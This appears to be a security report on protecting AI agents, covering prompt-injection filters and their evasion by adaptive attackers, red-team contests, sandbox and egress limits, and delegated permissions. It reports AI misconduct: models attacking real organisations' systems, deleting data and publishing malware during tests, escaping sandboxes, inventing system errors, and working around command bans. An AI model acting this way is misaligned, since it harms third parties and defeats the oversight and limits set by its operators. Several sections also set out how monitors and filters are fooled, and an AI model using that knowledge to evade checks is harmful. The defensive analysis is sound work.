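Anthropic's results for its model Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, show the second effect. When the model operated software through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 94% after 14 attempts and nearly 100% after 200. The measured figure after 200 was 78.6%, which fell to 57.1% with safeguards on. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

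The estimate can also be too low, because attackers learn from failures and can reuse a text that works. Once they have found one, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is far above 5%.

### Tests against fixed attacks

Liu's study is the most useful comparison of filters for agents, because it used the kind of text that agents read. The text came from two sets of simulated tasks: AgentDojo, which covers office work, travel, banking and workplace chat, and τ-bench, which covers customer service for a shop and an airline. Both include the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model or an attacker, so every result was harmless. Liu then planted published attack texts in the data, ran the same calls again and counted a result as injected if it had changed.

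The study also used BIPIA, a set of emails, tables and coding questions with planted instructions. Other evaluators had used BIPIA to recommend filters. The table gives results for five of the fifteen filters. It shows false alarms at the default threshold and detection rates at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless texts.

| Filter | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
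|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta, larger version) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

A company that chose its filter by BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which catches almost nothing on AgentDojo. Across all fifteen filters, the BIPIA and AgentDojo rankings were essentially unrelated. Even between the two sets of agent tasks, the detection rankings were only weakly related. The false-alarm rankings were much more closely related, so a company can learn more from someone else's test about false alarms than about detection.

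Training data explains much of the pattern. PIGuard was trained on 1,116 examples from BIPIA and on most of the attack texts that Liu planted in τ-bench, though the latter appeared in training as short prompts instead of tool results. Training on those texts gave no advantage, as PIGuard caught 52% of the attacks it had been trained on and 56% of the others. Liu found no overlap between the test sets and Horizon-Labs' training data, but that data did include instructions planted in documents and tool results. A filter seems to work best on text laid out like its training examples.

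The evidence on model judges is mixed. Liu's two judges caught between 54% and 78% of planted instructions on the agent tasks, fewer than the best classifiers. *CAITLYN* (2026) reports that judges caught every attack on AgentDojo with no false alarms, but only 50% and 63% of attacks on two harder sets. The two results on AgentDojo may differ because Liu used small models, while *CAITLYN* used the same model for the judge as for the agent.

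All of Liu's attacks were fixed texts from public collections. Liu treats the detection rates as upper limits because an attacker who targets a particular filter would get past it more often. The study also left out closed commercial filters and used simulated tool results, which are less messy than real ones.

### Tests in which attackers adapt

A fixed test shows whether a filter can stop known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapt, using an attack method suited to each defence. Most of the methods were automated searches that revised an attack over many rounds. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero.

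Four of the defences were filters placed around a model. The search got past Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor more than 90% of the time, and past PIGuard 71% of the time. Combining several filters did not solve the problem. Many of the successful texts resembled ordinary workplace messages, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many legitimate ones.

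These rates are for a well-equipped attacker. The search received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which an outsider usually would not get, and the researchers set no tight limit on computing power. But people also succeeded with less information. In a contest the researchers ran, more than 500 participants produced 123 successful attacks against the filters in the contest's strictest setting. Participants collectively succeeded in every scenario in a selected group, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

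Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth using, since they are easy to install and block unsophisticated attacks. Their test predates the 2026 filters that did best in Liu's comparison. Those newer filters may hold up better, but their high scores come from fixed attacks, as did the near-zero attack success rates that Nasr and colleagues overturned. Defences that restrict an agent's actions instead of screening its text have also mostly been tested on fixed attacks, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*.

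### Public competitions and developers' own results

Two large competitions measured how often attacks succeed against the models inside agents. They ranked models, not add-on filters, so they mainly show what can happen when a filter misses an attack.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest held in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people attempted about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Direct attacks through the chat worked in 5.7% of sessions, and indirect attacks through outside data worked in 27.1%. The gap is a strong reason to filter documents and tool results as well as typed messages. When the organisers then replayed a selection of the successful attacks, most models broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 tries.

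*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) set attackers a harder task. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final reply. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though newer models have since replaced both. These rates are lower because attacks had to be hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply gave no sign of it in roughly half of those.

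The contest also shows that attack attempts are far from independent. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model tested, at rates between 44% and 81%. One family of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so an attacker who finds such a text can use it against many companies.

The drop from 27.1% to 3% can't be read as progress between the two contests, because the 27.1% counts sessions, the 3% counts attempts, and the models, scenarios and definitions of success differed. Dziemian and colleagues also gave attackers more information than they would normally have, including the full conversation and the exact action to trigger. They present their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate for real deployments.

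Developers report much lower attack success rates for newer models. According to The Decoder, Anthropic found that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If the attempts were independent, each would have had about a 0.13% chance of success, far below the 5% in the earlier calculation.

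This is an improvement on demanding tests, but Anthropic chose the scenarios for its own browser results. The figures are also specific to the models and settings tested. No attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in a coding environment, but a majority did in a graphical one, so a company that connects a robust model to its own tools can't assume the published rate still applies.

### A correct answer can hide a compromised run

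An output guardrail that inspects only the final answer cannot detect a harmful action that leaves the answer correct, and better training cannot fix this. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this limit in *SINGED* by giving agents ordinary jobs, such as removing personal details from a document or transcribing speech. For each job, the agent could choose among three programs that all produced the right result. Two were harmless, but the third was a counterfeit that also did something forbidden, such as sending data to another address or reading an unrelated file.

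A real case inspired the design. OpenAI had released a tool for removing personal information from text, and someone published a copy that worked the same way but also loaded software that steals data.

In the main comparison, 20 models each did 75 runs. Agents ran the counterfeit in 167 of the 1,500 runs, or 11%. All 167 produced a correct result, so a filter on the final answer would have had no error to catch. An injection filter would have found nothing either, because neither the request nor the programs contained hostile instructions.

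Xu and colleagues also prove formally that a checker that sees only the request, input and output cannot tell a safe run from a compromised one when all three are the same in both runs. The checker has identical evidence in both cases, so it must treat them alike. If half the runs are compromised, it cannot identify them more accurately than chance. The proof does not apply to a checker that also receives a record of what the program did.

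Agents ran the counterfeit program in 162 of 500 runs when it was listed first, but in only five of 1,000 when it was listed second or third. Many agents inspected only the first program. In a separate test where the counterfeit was always listed first, telling agents to compare all three programs cut failures from 27 in 60 to none. The instruction worked less well when the harmful code was deeper in the program's components.

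Seven of the 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, never ran the counterfeit program when they had a choice. The same seven ran it in 55 of 175 runs when it was the only program available, so their avoiding it earlier depended partly on having a safe alternative.

The experiment used programs built to produce indistinguishable results, so 11% is not an estimate of how often this happens at work. The experiment does show where checks are needed. A guardrail on proposed tool calls could restrict the agent to approved programs, and a sandbox that blocks outside connections could stop the data from leaving even if the agent chose the wrong program.

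### What guardrails cost

The most visible drawback of guardrails is that they block legitimate work. False alarms can be rare on harmless prompts. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports rates between 0.1% and 2.2% for four filters. But Liu found that how well a filter does on ordinary prose does not predict how well it does on tool results. ProtectAI v2 flagged about 1% of business emails and 67% of the harmless tool results in τ-bench.

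Sometimes a small setting causes the false alarms. Sheltron, another filter in Liu's study, accepts a label stating where a text came from. It flagged 86% of harmless τ-bench results when they were labeled "other" and 4% when they were correctly labeled as tool results.

Models can also refuse reasonable requests without any filter. When Anthropic tested its models on harmless questions about sensitive subjects, Claude Fable 5.1 refused none of them through the API and 0.34% in the company's chat service, where it runs with standing instructions. But in Anthropic's coding tests related to cybersecurity, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor and also refused more legitimate ones.

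Guardrails also add delay. The detector in *CAITLYN* took 2.1 to 2.5 seconds per inspection, so an agent that reads 20 tool results and waits for each check would spend 42 to 50 seconds on screening. That hardly matters for an overnight job, but it would frustrate an employee waiting for a chat answer.

Strict rules may also lead an agent to make things up. Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, studied this problem at JPMorgan after a banking agent running on GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, invented error messages in response to a user's threat during a test. They use "guardrails" broadly, for instructions and workflow rules as well as filters.

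In their experiments, a second model played an increasingly frustrated customer, while software blocked the agent from doing what the customer wanted, such as opening a bill. The researchers then removed the agent's honest options one at a time. They deleted the billing data, barred the agent from stepping out of its role and eventually from retracting earlier statements.

While the agent still had those ways out, the researchers recorded no fabrication in 360 turns, but it did break other rules and leaked data 62 times. Under the tighter rules, it invented obstacles in six of eight long sessions. In one case it blamed a slow transfer between two computer systems, although its instructions mentioned no such transfer.

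Correcting the agent seemed to work only at the start. The agent used accurate billing data when the researchers supplied it before any fabrication, but ignored the same data when they supplied it after several invented replies. They ran only one trial of each condition.

This is early evidence from a single model. The setup also pushed the agent towards fabrication, since some added instructions permitted plausible explanations and hinted at invented obstacles. Still, the remedy takes little effort, because designers can always allow the agent to say that it cannot help or to pass the customer to a person. A filter on replies would probably miss the problem, because an invented system fault contains no private data or banned words. Rodríguez and colleagues suggest comparing the agent's claims with the state of the system, but they have not tested this.

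### What "guardrail enabled" tells an assessor

If the threshold, position and test results are unknown, "guardrail enabled" establishes only that some filter is attached to the agent. It gives no usable estimate of how many attacks get through or how much legitimate work the filter blocks. To judge the protection, an assessor needs to know:

- which messages, documents, tool results, tool calls and replies pass through the guardrail
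- what threshold it uses, and whether it blocks what it flags or only records it
- how many attacks it catches and how many harmless texts it flags, measured on the agent's own tool results
- whether the testers adapted their attacks to the guardrail, and how many attempts they had
- whether anyone has changed the filter, the model or the tools since the test

A scanner could read only the first two items from the agent's settings, and only if the platform records them.

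Suppose the technician who built the help-desk agent installs PIGuard at its default threshold and applies it to tool results. The agent passes the posture check. If its tasks resembled those in AgentDojo, the filter would stop about 60% of tasks without an attack, and staff would soon complain. The technician then raises the threshold until the filter flags only 1% of harmless tool results. The complaints stop and the agent passes the check again, but the filter now catches about 2% of planted instructions.

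## What do limits on code execution prevent?

Limits on code execution mainly prevent a harmful program from reaching files, credentials and outside systems, but do little to stop an agent from running it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do, and treats containment as a way to cap the damage. This cap matters because guardrails miss some attacks wherever their threshold is set. Several of the best-documented failures happened without anyone breaking through a sandbox, because there was no proper sandbox or someone had left its network connection open.

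### Five degrees of restriction

A developer can give an agent no code tool at all, or let it run code behind one of four kinds of barrier:

| Restriction | How it works | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code tool | The agent has no means of running code | All harm from code the model writes | Harm through other tools, such as email |
| Allowlist of commands | Software compares each command with a list of permitted ones | Careless use of an unlisted command | The same act through a permitted command or a script |
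| Restricted process | The operating system refuses the program access to unlisted files and network addresses | Reading a password file elsewhere on the computer | Damage to files the program may change, and attacks on the kernel, the core of the operating system |
| Container | The program has its own view of files and processes but shares the host's kernel | Interference with other programs on the host | Attacks on the shared kernel, and anything within reach over the network |
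| Separate virtual machine | The program runs on a simulated computer with its own kernel | Most ways of reaching the host, even if the program takes over the simulated computer | Damage to shared folders, and anything within reach over the network |

Developers can combine these barriers. *Secure Agent Harness Execution*, security vendor CrowdStrike's account of how it runs its own agents, describes restricted processes and containers inside virtual machines. CrowdStrike never relies on a restricted process alone, because an attack on the kernel could defeat the restrictions.

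Anthropic chooses the barrier partly by who uses the product. Its chat service runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code, its coding agent, runs as a restricted process on the developer's computer and asks the developer about exceptions. Claude Cowork, which is for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine because Anthropic doesn't expect its users to judge whether a command is safe.

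### Files, credentials, egress and computing power

Four more limits apply behind any of these barriers. File limits determine which folders the code can read or change. In Cowork, the code can access only the folders the user selects, and each can be read-only, writable, or writable without deletions. This protects the rest of the computer, but a harmful program can still damage any files it is allowed to change.

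Credentials are safest outside the sandbox. An agent needs a key to call its model provider, and harmful code running beside the agent could steal that key. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026), in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, conclude that developers must hide the key from the program that uses it. CrowdStrike does this with a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that adds the key to each outgoing request. Code inside the sandbox then has no key to steal, though it may still misuse the connection. Short-lived credentials also help, because a stolen one soon stops working.

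An egress limit that allows only approved addresses stops code from sending data directly to a stranger's server, but data can still leave through an approved address. Cowork has to allow traffic to Anthropic's own service, and a third party reported that files in a user's folder could be sent through that service to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox had worked as designed. Anthropic fixed the problem by letting through only requests that carry the virtual machine's own token. It now treats approving an address as permission to use every function available there.

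Caps on processor time and memory, which are separate from the step limit, stop a runaway program from using up the machine's resources. They don't stop harmful actions that take very little computing, such as deleting a database.

### Banning a command does not ban the act

Suppose the technician who built the help-desk agent forbids its code interpreter to use the operating system's delete command. The agent can still delete a file with a short Python program, and a filter that looks for the command's name won't catch it. The agent may do this just to finish its task after another method failed, even if no one is attacking it. Vyskočil and colleagues cite reports of agents that got around a ban on git, a program for managing versions of code, by doing the same work from a Python script.

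Allowing only listed commands is stricter than banning a few, but a permitted command may do far more than its usual job. If it can start another program, the agent can use it to do whatever that program can do.

A rule works better when it protects the file or the network connection itself. If the operating system doesn't let the agent's process delete a file, the attempt fails whether it comes from a command, a Python script or a program nobody anticipated. CrowdStrike still filters commands, but accepts that an unfamiliar one could get past the filter and relies on network and machine barriers to contain the result.

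### The help-desk agent after it runs harmful code

In this example, an employee uploads a spreadsheet containing planted instructions. The input guardrail misses them, and the help-desk agent's interpreter runs a program that collects salary records. The table compares two versions of the agent. One has a public network connection and the technician's credentials. The other has no outside connection, and its credential expires after 15 minutes.

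| Stage | Public network, technician's credentials | Closed egress, 15-minute credential |
|---|---|---|
| The harmful program starts | Yes | Yes |
| It looks for HR files | It can open everything the technician can open | It can open everything the temporary credential covers |
| It tries to send the files out | The files reach the attacker | The connection fails |
| It tries to send out the credential | The attacker can use it until it expires or someone cancels it | The connection fails, and the credential soon expires |
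| It tries to delete files | It succeeds if the technician has the right to delete them | It succeeds if the credential allows deletion and has not expired |

The attack begins the same way with or without these limits. If harmful code runs in one of every 10,000 tasks and the agent does 50,000 tasks a year, the company should expect about five such events a year in either case. The limits change how much damage each event does. The number of events could fall a little, because code without an outside connection can't download hostile files, or rise if staff supervise the agent less closely once it is in a sandbox.

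The second version still allows some harm. An expiry time limits how long a credential works but not what it opens, and fifteen minutes is 100 times as long as the deletion at PocketOS took. The technician should therefore also restrict the credential to the spreadsheet that the calculation needs. The program could also put salary figures into the agent's reply, which egress rules on the interpreter don't cover.

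In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that asked it, among routine steps, to send cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts with the same prompt. A guardrail had nothing unusual to detect because the request came from a legitimate user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outbound network traffic can stop this kind of failure.

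### Penetration tests of two proprietary systems

In a penetration test, security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025. Most earlier research had examined open-source agents, and the team wanted to know whether proprietary products, which usually go through stricter reviews, had the same weaknesses.

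The first system was an assistant for software projects on GitHub. It read a bug report, looked for the cause in the project's code and proposed a fix for a developer to approve. It could read files and run commands from an approved list. The researchers attacked a separate copy of the system. They had access to its code, but judged that a determined outsider could have inferred similar information. They considered attacks by someone who could only post bug reports and by a project owner who could also change the project's code.

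The second system let users build and publish their own chat agents. Its Python interpreter and tool builder both ran code on the provider's servers. Here the attacker was an ordinary user of the platform.

The researchers managed to run code of their choice on the servers of both systems and to connect from there to a machine outside:

| | GitHub assistant | Agent-building platform |
|---|---|---|
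| Privileges | Some approved commands could start other programs, so the list did not contain the agent | Python code ran without restrictions, in a container with access to sensitive resources on the host |
| Files | The container could reach cloud storage holding copies of other projects | The container held security certificates, internal addresses and data left over from earlier sessions |
| Network | Outgoing connections were open | Outgoing connections were open |

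Other safeguards did not make up for the missing limits. On the agent-building platform, the model identified a piece of code as potentially unsafe and ran it anyway. The tool builder had a test function that ran code without involving the model, so safety training could not help. The GitHub assistant's developers assumed that a user who assigned it a bug report consented to everything it then did, but attackers could hide text in the report that only the assistant would read. Monitoring raised no alarm because the activity came from trusted internal services.

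Eykholt and colleagues gave their findings to the teams responsible, with technical details to help fix the faults. They do not report which ones the teams fixed.

Two tests are too few to show how common such faults are, and the second platform had few restrictions by design, on the assumption that users would add safeguards before deploying an agent. Still, the faults are basic, and a posture check could have found several without an attack. Open outgoing connections and excessive privileges are visible in a container's settings. The hidden abilities of an approved command are much harder to find there, because the settings show only that a list of approved commands exists.

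### How well do sandboxes hold?

Even a strongly isolated virtual machine can leak data through its network connection. AWS's code interpreter runs in a small virtual machine, and AWS originally described the interpreter's "Sandbox" network mode as providing "complete isolation with no external access". The security company BeyondTrust (2026) found that this mode still let some traffic out, and showed that the traffic could carry data out. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, also found the isolation incomplete.

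BeyondTrust reported the problem in September 2025. AWS released a fix in November, withdrew it, and decided in December to change the documentation instead. AWS closed the route in April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published its findings. haitmg.pl's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, an independent test from later in April, found that the private-network mode still had a similar leak unless the customer added a separate filter. That mode is the only one that passes AWS's posture check.

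According to BeyondTrust, the default role in AWS's starter kit gave the interpreter read access to all the files in a customer's main storage service and access to every stored secret. The same leak would have exposed far less data if the interpreter's permissions had been narrow.

Flaws also occur in the software around the sandbox. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of research from 2023 to 2025, cites a study that found 19 flaws in 11 agent frameworks. Each flaw could let an attacker run code, though developers may have fixed them since. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that could run in Claude Code before the user had agreed to trust a project, which meant the protection started too late. Anthropic says the standard isolation software in its products has been dependable, and that the component that failed in Cowork was one it had built itself.

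Evidence on whether agents can break out comes mostly from the companies that run them. CrowdStrike, which sells security products, reports that none of its attack-testing agents has escaped, but it does not say how many attempts it made. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a review of recent internal tests. In the tests that used Anthropic's own sandbox software, reviewers found no case of a model breaking through to outside resources. They found several misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

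Anthropic has also measured how often its models try to escape a sandbox, using simulated coding tasks that a model could not complete without probing or crossing the sandbox boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted to cross in 70% of runs, Claude Mythos 5 in 59%, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. These figures don't measure the strength of a real sandbox, but they do suggest that training can reduce the number of attempts.

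In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Sandboxes that contained earlier agents may therefore fail to contain newer, more capable ones. Customers also struggle to compare sandbox products. The software developer Willison (2026) complains that sandbox makers rarely document them well enough for outsiders to know how far to trust them.

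### Claude models on the open internet

In 2026, Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and must retrieve hidden information from a target machine. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. The models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic adds to its released products, as is usual in such tests.

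Anthropic has disclosed four incidents, involving seven test runs. Each run lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
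| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public software repository; 15 real systems ran it, and the model went on to access a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Searched roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The malicious package was available for about an hour before PyPI's own security systems removed it.

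Anthropic found the first three cases after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to examine 141,006 of its own test runs, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review began on July 23, and Anthropic had found all three incidents by the next day. It reached two of the three affected organisations before publishing its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

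The fourth incident happened in January but was not discovered until August, because the first search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using software to select 9.2 million for Claude to review more closely. The search found no other cases as serious as the four.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had received false information about their surroundings. By September, it had also found two faults in the models. They explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

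The change followed experiments in which researchers restarted the models partway through the recorded runs and altered the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the environment was real barely changed what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most of its reruns. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate all four incidents.

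The open connection remains just as important. Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. McKerchar similarly argues in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security vendor Sophos, that long-established security fundamentals decided the outcome.

### Would an egress check have caught the fault?

Trying to open an outside connection from each test machine would very probably have exposed the fault. Anthropic says that carefully validating internet access before the tests would have helped. It now asks its testing partners to verify before every evaluation that a machine's only outside connection is to the model.

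A scanner that only read stored settings might have missed the problem. The machines were part of another company's environment, so Anthropic's scanner would have needed access to it. The fault also arose from a misunderstanding between the two companies. Unless someone had recorded that the machines had to be offline, a scanner would have had no rule to check the open connection against.

Three other incidents from the same year show what an egress check can and cannot do. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that a misconfigured sandbox also let one of Meta's internal models reach the internet, which an egress check should have caught. At OpenAI, the sandbox would probably have passed the check, because nobody yet knew about the flaw the models used. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 took unauthorised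 actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access, so the check would have reported a connection they wanted.

Guardrails would have been less reliable than closing the connection. Anthropic replayed the first three incidents through the classifier that screens Claude Code's actions when it runs without step-by-step approval. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. A separate monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

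### What the limits cost

Closed networks and narrow permissions block legitimate work. Vyskočil and colleagues argue that coding agents are useful largely because they can install missing components, look up information and correct their own errors without waiting for a person. An agent without internet access can't install components or look up information unless someone supplies them in advance. The help-desk agent loses almost nothing, because it can add up leave balances without the internet.

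Having a person approve each action can replace a fixed boundary, but it quickly wears people down. Claude Code users originally had to approve every file change, command and use of the network, and they approved about 93% of requests. Most of those requests were probably reasonable, so the figure doesn't show that users approved harmful actions, but Anthropic found that people pay less attention to each request as the number grows. A sandbox takes work to build, but when Anthropic added one, the number of requests fell by 84% because the agent could work freely inside it.

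Limiting code execution can take considerable work. In the first version of Anthropic's Cowork, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside and left only code execution inside. The virtual machine also hid the agent's activity from the security software that companies run on their computers. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but that is slower than live monitoring.

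Detailed permissions can themselves lead to mistakes. Eykholt and colleagues examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as it stood in February 2026. Its permission lists apply at several levels, with complicated rules about which list takes priority. Users may weaken a protection without realising it, and an audit can miss the mistake because the written policy is valid but isn't what the user meant.

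A leading laboratory can also lose research time. After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused its external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its higher-risk training environments. Earlier in the year it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, which covered much more than sandboxes.

### How many agents run in a sandbox?

Practice varies even inside the leading laboratories. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic reports that it sandboxes only some of its internal agents, while OpenAI requires isolation for any work that runs model-written or otherwise untrusted code. Neither statement includes a percentage. Anthropic says it uses either sandboxes or classifiers that screen actions for its most autonomous internal agents, so even some of those may run without a sandbox. It also blocks outgoing traffic from its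 computing clusters by default.

A general policy can still leave gaps. A commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report (rud.is, 2026) describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic's logging and automated monitoring did not cover that employee's AI use.

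Figures for agents outside the laboratories cover safeguards in general, including sandboxes. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) relays Anthropic's finding that 80% of tool calls made through its programming interface had some kind of safeguard and 73% had some human involvement. A safeguard could be a permission setting or a person's approval, so the share of agents in a sandbox could be much lower than 80%. OpenClaw can run tools in a container, but by default its main session runs outside any sandbox, usually with all the user's rights on the computer.

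Independent inspection could replace some of these companies' own accounts. Charnock and colleagues propose giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they could review which agents run without a sandbox and test whether a capable model can escape from one. METR has inspected Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents in this way. As far as Charnock and colleagues know, nobody has done the same for sandboxes and permissions.

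## What changes when everyone in an organisation can use an agent?

Sharing an agent with a whole organisation exposes little if the agent uses each person's own permissions. If it uses its maker's permissions, everyone who can talk to it can reach whatever the maker can. People often confuse the setting for who may talk to the agent with the setting for whose permissions it uses when it opens a file or changes a record.

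Suppose 40 people at the invented company have permission to open the HR folder, including the technician who built the help-desk agent. The agent opens the folder with the technician's credentials and answers questions from all 5,000 staff. Without any attack, 125 times as many people can now get information from the folder. An administrator who checked the folder's permission list would still see the same 40 names.

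### The access rule in symbols

Let U be everything a user may do without the agent, such as read a particular file or delete a particular record. Let A be everything the agent's credentials and connections allow. If the agent acts with its own or its maker's rights, the user's total reach R is the union of the two sets, which means everything in either one:

R = U ∪ A

With delegated permission, the user's reach through the agent, T, is the intersection, which means only what is in both:

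T = U ∩ A

For example, suppose a warehouse worker is allowed to read the staff handbook and their own payslip, and the agent is connected to the handbook, the IT guides and the HR folder. With maker authentication, the worker can reach all three sources through the agent, whereas with delegated permission the agent can show them only the handbook.

Under delegation, an agent can reach only what both it and the user are allowed to reach, so the user gains no new access. Under maker authentication, the user gains access to anything the agent can reach that they couldn't reach themselves, so the damage depends on what the credentials open. For example, an agent that can read only the canteen menu could safely use anyone's credentials.

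The union is an upper limit, because an agent may have no tool for some things its credentials allow, or it may refuse a request. But a refusal depends on the model's judgement, so an assessor should assume that a persistent user can reach everything in A.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when it has more rights than its user and ends up using them on the user's behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story from the 1970s about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code, was allowed to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. That directory also held the company's billing file. Users could choose a file to receive debugging output, and one user chose the billing file. The compiler overwrote the billing file because it had permission to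 change it, even though the user didn't.

The compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. Forbidding it to write to the billing file would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and might later hold more. Hardy preferred to replace file names with "capabilities", references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. A user who has no right to the billing file cannot give the compiler a capability for it. Delegated permission similarly ties each request to the authority of the person who made it.

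AI agents make the problem harder to control. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent's decisions depend on the wording of its prompt and can vary from run to run, whereas an ordinary program follows fixed rules. A hostile request can also arrive inside a document or email, and authority may pass through several people, services and other agents before anything happens. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever is instructing them.

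The help-desk agent can disclose information it shouldn't without receiving a hostile request. A question about a colleague's salary is routine from a payroll officer but not from a warehouse worker. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, argue that whether an action is a breach depends on its context, including who asked for it and what information that person may receive. A guardrail that receives only the text of the question cannot tell which of the two employees asked it.

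### Why makers choose the wide settings

Most of these settings start as conveniences. Microsoft says makers share agents broadly because it is fast and easy, and that some turn off sign-in for testing and never turn it back on. Maker authentication also often starts during testing, and the published agent then keeps the same elevated permissions for every user.

On a Microsoft help forum, Duffy (2026) described the appeal of sharing one person's access. Duffy wanted colleagues to get answers from ServiceNow, a platform for managing IT requests and other office work, and reasoned that one person's read-only access was enough. Switching the tool to "maker-provided credentials" worked, and a co-worker had already found the same solution.

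That may have been a sensible choice for harmless records, but the same menu option also works for a salary database, and the maker may not think about the difference.

Default settings let an agent's maker choose whose credentials it uses and how widely to share it. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, makers can choose their own credentials or the user's, unless an administrator removes one of the options. In Agent Builder, a simpler Microsoft tool, a new agent is private until its maker shares it, but by default anyone can share an agent with the whole organisation.

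Organisations that set an agent's permissions in a hurry tend to leave them in place. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Help Net Security, in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do. Organisations therefore plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but seldom do.

### What each control changes

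The table applies different settings to the help-desk agent. It assumes an IT team of 25 members, of whom only the technician already has access to the HR folder.

| Settings | Who can reach the HR folder's contents |
|---|---|
| No sign-in, technician's credentials | Anyone with the link, possibly including outsiders |
| Sign-in, all staff, technician's credentials | 5,000 people |
| Sign-in, IT team only, technician's credentials | 64 people |
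| Sign-in, all staff, delegated permission | 40 people |
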